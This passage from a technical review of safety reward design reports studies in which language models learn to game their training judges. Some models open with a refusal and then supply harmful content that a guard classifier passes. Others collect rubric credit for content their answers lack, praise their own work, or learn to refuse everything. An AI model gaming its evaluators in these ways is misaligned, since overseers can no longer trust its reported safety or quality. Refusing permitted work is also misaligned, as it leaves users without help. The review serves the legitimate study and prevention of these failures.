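A developer can still use the measure as a warning sign, because it shows whether the reward and a better judge disagree on the replies that training is reinforcing. But the measure requires that better judge, and the judge's mistakes carry over into it.

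### Five points for one sentence

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points to the exact reply "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", whatever the prompt. Other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and all others lost 1. Replies also lost half a point for every five words beyond 15, so a helpful 100-word answer scored −9.5. The best policy under this reward is to give that exact refusal to every prompt.

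The test compares how three training algorithms respond. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that limits and averages updates differently.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2B (%) | Hacking rate, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53 across all sizes | 48–53 across all sizes |
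| RLOO | 67–68 across all sizes | 67–68 across all sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2 | 45.5 |

GRPO responds less strongly than RLOO because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight replies happens to be the rewarded sentence and earns 5 points, while the other seven each lose 1, RLOO gives the sentence an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO gives it 2.65, and would still give it 2.65 if the sentence had earned 500 points. The division therefore limits the damage from an absurdly large reward, though it also cancels the penalty sizes a designer chose.

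Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a developer is unsure about the reward. But successful training on the reward they tested produces hacking, so the algorithm with the lowest hacking rate may just be the slowest to learn. Their training curves fit this explanation, since RLOO reached a high reward first and GRPO last. Each run made only two passes over 500 training prompts, so the test does not show how much GRPO would hack after longer training. If GRPO does learn more slowly, it would also take longer to learn from a good reward.

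DAPO's improvement with size is harder to explain. Its hacking rate had already fallen to 48.5% at 4 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that DAPO's separate limits on raising and lowering probabilities help larger models keep their replies varied. However, their published settings list only one limit, 0.2, so it is unclear whether the two limits differed.

### Harmful replies that open with a refusal

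The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns that a text model rewarded only for safety may learn to refuse every request. Its guard-only reward also treated replies in the guard's intermediate "controversial" category as unsafe, which strengthened the incentive to refuse. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also lists over-cautious refusals among its examples of reward hacking in dialogue.

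There is much less evidence that text models learn to exploit errors in a safety judge. Most studies test the judge by adding misleading wording to finished replies, without training a model against it.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added a sentence of refusal to harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. In one test set, at least one of three such sentences, placed at the start, changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the harmful replies. Unrelated or neutral sentences changed it for only 0.7%. The probable cause is WildGuard's training data, which contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A guard can therefore learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety without learning to assess what follows. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies, including redirections and explanations of harm, changed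 their verdicts in only about 5% of cases, roughly as often as they did with neutral sentences.

This matters for IntentionReasoner and WaltzRL, which used WildGuard in both training and testing. Neither study reports that its models learned to add empty refusals, but WildGuard could have missed them.

Judges that compare two replies can have the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) gave eleven language models pairs of replies that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. The two were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic version, and GPT-4o had a net preference of 83% for it. Command R preferred the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win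 rate by at most 15 percentage points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models. Still, a reward based on such comparisons, like MOSAIC's, could teach a model to apologise before doing something it shouldn't.

### Training against the judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens during training. The study used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. On harmful prompts, the main reward was 1 minus the judge's estimated probability that the reply was harmful. On all other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the reply was a refusal. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, checked the replies without affecting the reward.

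The key measure is passed harm, the share of replies to harmful prompts that a checking judge classifies as harmful but the training judge classifies as safe with high confidence. In one run where WildGuard provided the reward for Llama, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01%, with gpt-oss as the checking judge. Most of the replies behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Feng and colleagues' test would predict this pattern.

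In that run, gpt-oss classified about 10% of replies to harmful prompts as harmful before training and about 3% after, but the share of these harmful replies that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 10% to 66%. Training removed most of the harmful replies that WildGuard detected while increasing the number it missed, so a developer who relied on WildGuard would have seen only the improvement.

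The finding is tentative. In a second run the rise was smaller and not statistically significant, and Qwen3Guard found no clear rise in either run. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 late replies of this kind unsafe, so it may share WildGuard's weakness, or gpt-oss may be too strict. No human reviewed the replies from these runs. In Lee and colleagues' human check of other runs, only 13.3% of the replies that Qwen3Guard had flagged and the training judge had passed were harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. However, both WildGuard-trained models had higher harm scores than the original model on StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark of harmful requests (0.046 and 0.031, versus 0.018).

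The same experiments suggest that models don't always find a judge's blind spots. Jev is a commercial judge that returns probabilities. In all 11 runs that used its probability as the reward, passed harm fell, as measured by Qwen3Guard. Added opinions, appeals to authority and claims about the reply's own safety changed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts on harmful replies. That test did not use refusal sentences, so it does not show whether the wording that misled WildGuard would also mislead Jev.

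When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a reward of 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off, passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. With this cut-off, a reply with a 45% estimated chance of harm gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance, so making a borderline reply safer brings no extra reward. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight replies got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Successful attacks on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, nevertheless fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted the reward.

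A stronger judge may not solve the problem. Jev confidently passed ten replies that human reviewers labelled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. The sample is very small, and people disagreed about some of the replies, but the result suggests that different judges tend to miss the same replies.

### Vague answers and empty claims

On harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues' main reward depends only on whether the model refuses, so a careless answer earns as much as a careful one. Llama models trained with it won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original Llama on ordinary instructions, where 50% would mean equal quality. The trained Qwen models won 17% and 20%. Adding a helpfulness score to the reward for harmless prompts raised the win rates to 59% and 53% for Llama and to 44% and 47% for Qwen. These results show that penalising refusals is not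 enough to get useful answers, though they do not show whether the poorer answers were vague, short or wrong.

A helpfulness judge can also give credit for content that an answer doesn't contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. To find undeserved credit, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and used three stronger models to check whether the answer met them.

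With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% later. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. In 36% of the errors, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion; in 35%, the judge inferred something the answer did not state; and in 21%, the answer only dealt with the right topic.

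Safe completion depends on similar judgments, although these were not safety tasks. A judge must decide whether a partial answer to the fireworks question is useful to the user. If it rewards a reply for mentioning permits and certified equipment in general terms, training does little to make the model explain how to obtain either. No experiment here measures how often safe-completion training produces such replies.

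Mahmoud and colleagues also found a wrong incentive that remained after they improved the judge. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they assessed overall quality without it. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including information, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better judge applied the rubric more faithfully, but that could not make up for what the rubric left out.

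Models can also learn to praise their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when its reply lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. By step 600, all eight replies in 41.2% of the groups received full marks, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between replies in those groups. The researchers regraded the replies with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

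*Doctor-R1* (2025) reports a milder case in a model trained to interview patients. Early in training, the model raised its empathy score by repeating sympathetic remarks that contained little information. The developers found these instances, which they described as minor, by reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. A safety reward that gives points for an apology or a kind tone, like the soft-refusal rules in Rule-Based Rewards, could encourage the same behavior.

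## How do designers set and adjust the penalties?

After removing the wrong incentives from a reward, designers still have to choose its numerical values. In practice, they train models with several values, measure the resulting errors and adjust. They could calculate the values from the break-even formulas if they knew how bad each error was, the model could estimate the chance of harm and the judge made no mistakes.

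### Sweeping one penalty

In a weight sweep, the designer trains the same model several times, changing one number between runs. The invented results below show five runs with different penalties for unsafe compliance.

| Penalty | Unsafe compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Total cost, k = 100 | Total cost, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 14.0 | 122.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10.0 | 73.0 |
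| 4 | 4 | 5 | **9.0** | 45.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 10 | 12.9 | **39.9** |
| 16 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.3 | 44.8 |

Plotted against each other, the two error rates form a curve. None of the five runs beats another on both errors, so the curve alone cannot settle the choice. The designer also needs to know how common harmful requests are in use, and how many over-refusals are as bad as one unsafe answer. The last two columns call that number k and assume that one request in 100 is harmful. The cost of 100 requests, counted in over-refusals, is then

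cost = k × unsafe compliance rate + 99 × over-refusal rate

The best penalty is 4 when k = 100 and 8 when k = 1,000. Raising the penalty from 4 to 8 lowers unsafe compliance by one point but raises over-refusal by five points, which is worthwhile only if k is above 495.

Small tests can miss these differences. On 250 harmless prompts, a measured over-refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish the runs with penalties of 2 and 4. With 2,500 prompts, the margin falls to about 0.9 points.

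Mu and colleagues set their weights by hand and tried them at two sizes, which amounts to a two-point sweep. When a reward has many terms, a designer can first fix their order of importance and then sweep the weight of one term. Cai and colleagues set such an order by weighting safety well above over-refusal and efficiency.

### Why a good weight does not carry over

A penalty of 4 has no meaning apart from the judge, the prompts and the algorithm that the designer tuned it with.

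The effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale the judge uses to score harm. Suppose one judge uses an open-ended scale and gives a safe answer −3 and an unsafe one +5, while another gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With a weight of 2, the unsafe answer loses 16 points more than the safe one under the first judge, but only 1.6 points more under the second. If the unsafe answer is also 3 points more helpful, the same weight trains the model to give the safe answer with the first judge and the unsafe answer with the second.

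A judge's mistakes also change a penalty's effect. If a judge wrongly flags one in five safe partial answers, a penalty of 4 lowers their average reward by 0.8, more than the 0.7 that a rewrite of a harmless request earned for helpfulness in the earlier example. A penalty of 8 would lower it by 1.6. With the 0.1 charge for rewriting, that rewrite would earn an average of 0.7 − 1.6 − 0.1 = −1.0, less than the −0.5 for refusing. By raising the penalty to improve safety, the designer would have taught the model to refuse where it could have helped.

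The mix of training prompts matters because it determines how likely a prompt is to be harmful. If the training algorithm preserves penalty sizes, doubling the odds that a prompt is harmful shifts the point at which the model switches between answering and refusing as far as doubling the penalty would. A designer who changes both at once cannot tell which change caused the shift.

Whether the size of the penalty matters depends on the algorithm. PPO preserves the size, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel it, so a weight tuned under PPO may have very little effect under GRPO. This conclusion is based on the algebra and on Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiment. A direct test would be to train a model with the same safety weight under both algorithms and compare the refusals.

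### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In an older approach, the designer chooses an acceptable level of harm and the training program calculates the penalty's weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between replies determine the reward.

The annotators ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each reply safe or unsafe. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could therefore rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. The annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

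The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, whose score is positive for a harmful reply and negative for a harmless one. Ideally, no reply would have a positive cost. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, Dai and colleagues settled for a limit on the average:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

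The program handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable weight on the cost. It trains the model to maximise

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost − limit)

and after each step it updates the multiplier:

ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × (average cost − limit)

Here α sets how fast λ changes, and a moving average of recent scores estimates the average cost. In the second and third rounds of training, the limit was −3 and α was 0.04. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the model is 2 points over the limit, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92. The penalty therefore grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. The program also divides each update to the model by 1 + λ, so that a large λ shifts weight from helpfulness to cost without making the updates larger.

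For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained the same starting model, Alpaca-7B, with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then used GPT-4 to compare the replies with those of the starting model. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the moving multiplier did.

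This does not show that a fixed weight must do worse. If λ settled at 1.4, for example, the final objective would be the same as with a fixed weight of 1.4, and the sweep included no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The moving multiplier may have helped because it changed during training, or because it settled on a value that the sweep left out. Either would be useful, since the method needed one training run instead of seven.

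After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the replies more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the later rounds added new attack prompts, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the multiplier. Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness by preference and did not count how often the model refused harmless prompts.

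Designers also have to tune the limit. Dai and colleagues tightened it from 0 to −3 after the first round, but the value −3 is specific to their cost model's scale.

### When very safe replies offset unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object that a model can meet a safety limit on average while still giving some unsafe replies, which they call "safety compensation" (*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*).

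For example, a model might answer two prompts under an average cost limit of 0. Its reply to a Python question has a cost of −3, and its reply to a fireworks question has a cost of +2 because it reveals some firing figures. The average is −0.5, so the model meets the limit. Safe RLHF would then lower the penalty weight λ, although half of the replies are unsafe.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe reply counts as 0 however safe it is. The objective becomes

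average of [helpfulness − λ × max(C, 0)]

For the two prompts the rectified costs are 0 and 2, with an average of 1. The multiplier then changes by

λ (new) = min(λ (old) + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max)

With α = 0.04, λ rises from 1 to 1.04, whereas the Safe RLHF update with the same values lowers it to 0.98.

Rectifying the cost also affects refusals. Suppose a safe partial answer has a helpfulness score of 2 and a cost of −3, while a bare refusal has a helpfulness score of −1 and a cost of −8. With λ = 1 and the ordinary cost, the reward is 2 + 3 = 5 for the partial answer and −1 + 8 = 7 for the refusal, so training favours the refusal for being safer than necessary. The rectified cost treats negative costs as zero, so the rewards become 2 and −1, and training favours the partial answer.

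Peng and colleagues looked for safety compensation in training by starting with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training the model to keep its average cost below the limit did not make it safer, but training it with RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies.

Their main comparison also includes SACPO, a method that trains on preference pairs for helpfulness and for safety in turn.

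| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Safe replies, cost model (%) | Safe replies, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Supervised examples only | – | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
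| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO was the safest method for both models and did not lower the helpfulness score. The cost model used for the fourth column also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's lower figures are the better guide, though GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts. The Llama results are the fairer comparison because the Alpaca-7B results for Safe RLHF and SACPO come from models that their developers had released.

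Peng and colleagues attribute the gap between Safe RLHF and RePO to rectifying the cost. However, RePO's multiplier λ also never falls, and that alone could make a model more cautious. A multiplier that cannot fall is risky when the cost model makes mistakes. If the cost model wrongly flags some safe replies, the average rectified cost never reaches zero, and λ climbs to its cap, λ_max. The cap then acts as a fixed penalty weight that the designer chose without testing a range of values.

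### A fixed penalty above the limit

Later work has returned to fixed penalties. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues removed the moving multiplier and set the objective to

average helpfulness − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

Here λ is constant, and the penalty applies only while the average is over the limit. Exceeding the limit by ε incurs a penalty of λε, and a policy can gain at most the full range of the helpfulness score in return. The best policy therefore exceeds the limit by at most that range divided by λ. But if helpfulness varied by 10 points and λ were 30, the excess could still be 0.33, which is large on this cost model's scale from 0 to 1.

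The formula penalizes replies only when their average cost exceeds the limit, so safety compensation can still occur. With a limit of 0.5, two replies with costs of 0.05 and 0.9 carry no penalty because their average is 0.475. Pandit and colleagues chose to limit the average, arguing that a limit on every possible reply would make training brittle.

Pandit and colleagues compared a varying penalty weight, λ, with a fixed one. When λ varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts moved into the safe region. A fixed λ of 30 made all the replies safe by the cost model's measure but lowered the helpfulness score of many. The fixed weight was also several times larger, so the comparison does not separate the effect of fixing the weight from the effect of raising it. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the right value depends on the task.

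The bigger change may have been to the cost model, which judges the replies. The researchers trained a new one on 2,500 replies labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings. They object to rankings because a cost model has to score one of two harmless replies as worse, which can push a safe reply into the unsafe range. They then trained four versions, and human evaluators labelled the replies.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (%) | Safe and helpful (%) |
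|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| New | Moving multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6 | 90.3 |

Changing only the penalty rule added 6.3 points of safety, and changing only the judge added 11.3. Changing both added 29.6, more than the sum of the separate gains, so a penalty rule seems to improve safety much more when it acts on accurate scores.

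The old cost model did very badly on XSTest. It classified 18 of Safe RLHF's replies to the 250 safe questions as proper answers, while human reviewers accepted 221. It also rated as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the reply mentioned picking locks. Dai and colleagues had measured 85% to 96% accuracy for their cost models on their own test data, so the model may fail mainly on harmless text with alarming words, the kind that produces over-refusal. The new cost model is also biased, because its labels count any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. A developer who wants partial answers to dual-use prompts would need different labels.

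A designer can also apply the penalty after training. Pandit and colleagues had the model write ten replies to each prompt and chose the one with the highest value of helpfulness − λ × max(cost − limit, 0), which penalises each reply separately. Of the 80 replies chosen this way, a human expert judged 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 44 when both the replies and the scores came from Safe RLHF. The model has to write ten replies instead of one, but the operator can change λ without retraining.

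*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) likewise makes the trade-off while the model writes, without changing its weights. Other successors keep the training but change the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. The average limit is still in use. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that read images, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with a penalty that grows when the average cost is too high.

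### Which tokens receive the reward

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before the answer, so a designer must decide whether a reward applies to the thinking, the answer or both. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) shows that this choice can determine whether training works.

They suspected that models refuse too much because their reasoning merely confirms a decision already made. Their method rewards the model for exploring how a harmful request could be fulfilled and then giving a safe answer. The hope is that a model that has worked through the harmful reading of a prompt can better tell whether the harmless reading is the right one. They continued training a model with 1.5 billion parameters from Kim and colleagues' earlier work, which used separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts the new reward has two parts:

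reasoning reward = harm score of the reasoning, but at most 0.3

answer reward = 1 − harm score of the answer

At first, Kim and Kumar added the two parts and applied the sum to every token, the unit of text a model writes. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harm spread to the reasoning on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

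The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose four replies all have perfectly safe answers, and their reasoning rewards are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. Their total rewards differ only because of the reasoning, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these small gaps into advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training then reinforces every token of the fourth reply, including its answer, which is no better than the others. Adding the two rewards can also favour an unsafe answer. A reply with reasoning worth 0.3 and an answer worth 0.8 earns 1.1, while a reply with harmless reasoning and a perfectly safe answer earns 1.0.

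Kim and Kumar then trained only on replies whose answers had less than the maximum safety reward. The reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. Harmful reasoning tends to lead to harmful answers in the starting model, so the training improved the answers by making the reasoning safer.

The version that worked gives each segment its own reward. The program calculates one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens, each with its own mean and standard deviation. In the example with four safe answers, the answer tokens would all have an advantage of zero. Harmful reasoning increased but stayed under control, and the answers remained safe.

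The resulting model best balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless prompts among the models Kim and Kumar compared, including a 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier work. Its combined score was 0.93, against 0.91 for the summed reward and 0.89 for a reward based on the answer alone. These gaps are small, and the score is a poor basis for choosing a setting. It is the square root of the average of two squared rates, one for resisting attacks and one for answering harmless prompts, so a model that resisted every attack by refusing every prompt would still score 0.71.

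Quality also varied between checkpoints and between training runs, so Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four separately trained models. They did the same for models trained with the alternative rewards. Another drawback of their method is that if developers show the model's reasoning to users, the harmful exploration would be visible even when the answer is safe.

### Choosing and changing the prompt mix

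Kim and Kumar used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Most of the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but one in ten came from OR-Bench and looked harmful. Without prompts like these, a model can earn full reward by refusing anything with alarming words, because it is never penalised for refusing a harmless prompt that contains them.

The best mix of training prompts changes as the model learns. In Dai and colleagues' work, most of the original safety prompts eventually stopped causing unsafe replies, so before the second and third rounds the researchers attacked the current model and added new prompts that caused them. Updating the prompts matters even more under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a prompt once all the replies to it earn the same reward.

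Changing the mix of prompts also changes how strict an average cost limit is. Suppose a model's replies average a cost of −6 on harmless prompts and +2 on harmful ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is −2, which breaks a limit of −3. If 80% of the prompts are harmless, the same model averages −4.4 and passes. A designer who adds harmless prompts to reduce over-refusal therefore unintentionally loosens the safety limit. A per-reply penalty such as RePO's prevents low costs on harmless prompts from offsetting high costs on harmful ones, but a larger share of harmless prompts still lowers the average penalty. Either way, the designer should keep the test prompts the same when changing the training mix, so that error rates from different runs are comparable.

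### Checks that catch a bad setting

Designers cannot tell from the training reward that its weights are wrong, because the reward also rises when a model learns to refuse everything. They can detect that failure directly by measuring how often the model refuses harmless prompts. They need at least two sets of these prompts: ordinary requests, which show what most users will experience, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, which a model starts refusing sooner when a penalty is too large. Developers who serve specialists need another set for each risky field.

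The over-refusal rates that developers publish give a rough idea of what is achievable, but they cannot serve as targets for a different test because they vary with the model and the prompts. In OpenAI's 2026 system cards, over-refusal of benign biology prompts ranged from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30% for GPT-5.4. SecureBio measured about twice OpenAI's rate for GPT-6 Astra, but it used its own benign requests and tested with the product's safeguards switched on.

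A judge not used in training can catch replies that exploit the training judge, as seems to have happened in one of Lee and colleagues' runs with WildGuard. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate applies the same idea to replies that training has just reinforced. But two judges can miss the same problems, especially if they come from the same model family or were trained on similar labels.

People therefore still need to read samples. Of 898 replies that Pandit and colleagues' cost model had passed as safe, human experts found 56 unsafe, or about 6%. A sample of 100 such replies would contain about six unsafe ones on average, but rarer failures take more reading. If a random sample of 300 replies contains no unsafe ones, readers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Readers can find failures more efficiently by choosing replies on which two judges disagree, along with some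 refusals of harmless prompts and some of the highest-scoring partial answers.

In methods that use a multiplier, λ, its value can be another warning sign. If λ keeps rising while human readers find the replies safe, the judge is probably flagging harmless text or the limit can't be met. Raising the cap on λ would then only produce more refusals.

### A tuning procedure

The studies tested these steps separately, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. None of them tested the whole sequence.

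| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Have people label a sample of replies, including refusals and partial answers, and correct the judge before tuning any weight. | Tested in part. A new cost model made replies safer under both of Pandit and colleagues' penalty rules. |
| 2. Mix harmful prompts with ordinary ones and harmless lookalikes. | Tested. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts, and adding lookalikes reduced refusals without a loss of safety. |
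| 3. Use an algorithm that preserves the size of the penalties. | Tested on forecasting, not on refusals. |
| 4. Penalise each unsafe reply, and give no extra credit for being safer than necessary. | Tested on two small models by Peng and colleagues, without refusal rates for harmless prompts. |
| 5. If the reasoning has its own reward, apply it only to the reasoning tokens. | Tested on one model with 1.5 billion parameters by Kim and Kumar. |
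| 6. Sweep the penalty for unsafe compliance in large steps, such as doublings, with everything else fixed. | Tested. Dai and colleagues' seven weights showed clear failures at both ends of the range. |
| 7. Choose the run with the lowest total cost, given how common harmful requests are in use and how bad each error is. | Not tested. It follows from the arithmetic, and the value of k is a judgement. |
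| 8. Check the chosen run with new harmless prompts, a second judge and human readers. | Tested as a way of finding faults, not as a way of choosing better weights. |
| 9. Repeat the sweep whenever the judge, the prompt mix or the algorithm changes. | Not tested directly. It follows from how each of them changes the effect of a penalty. |
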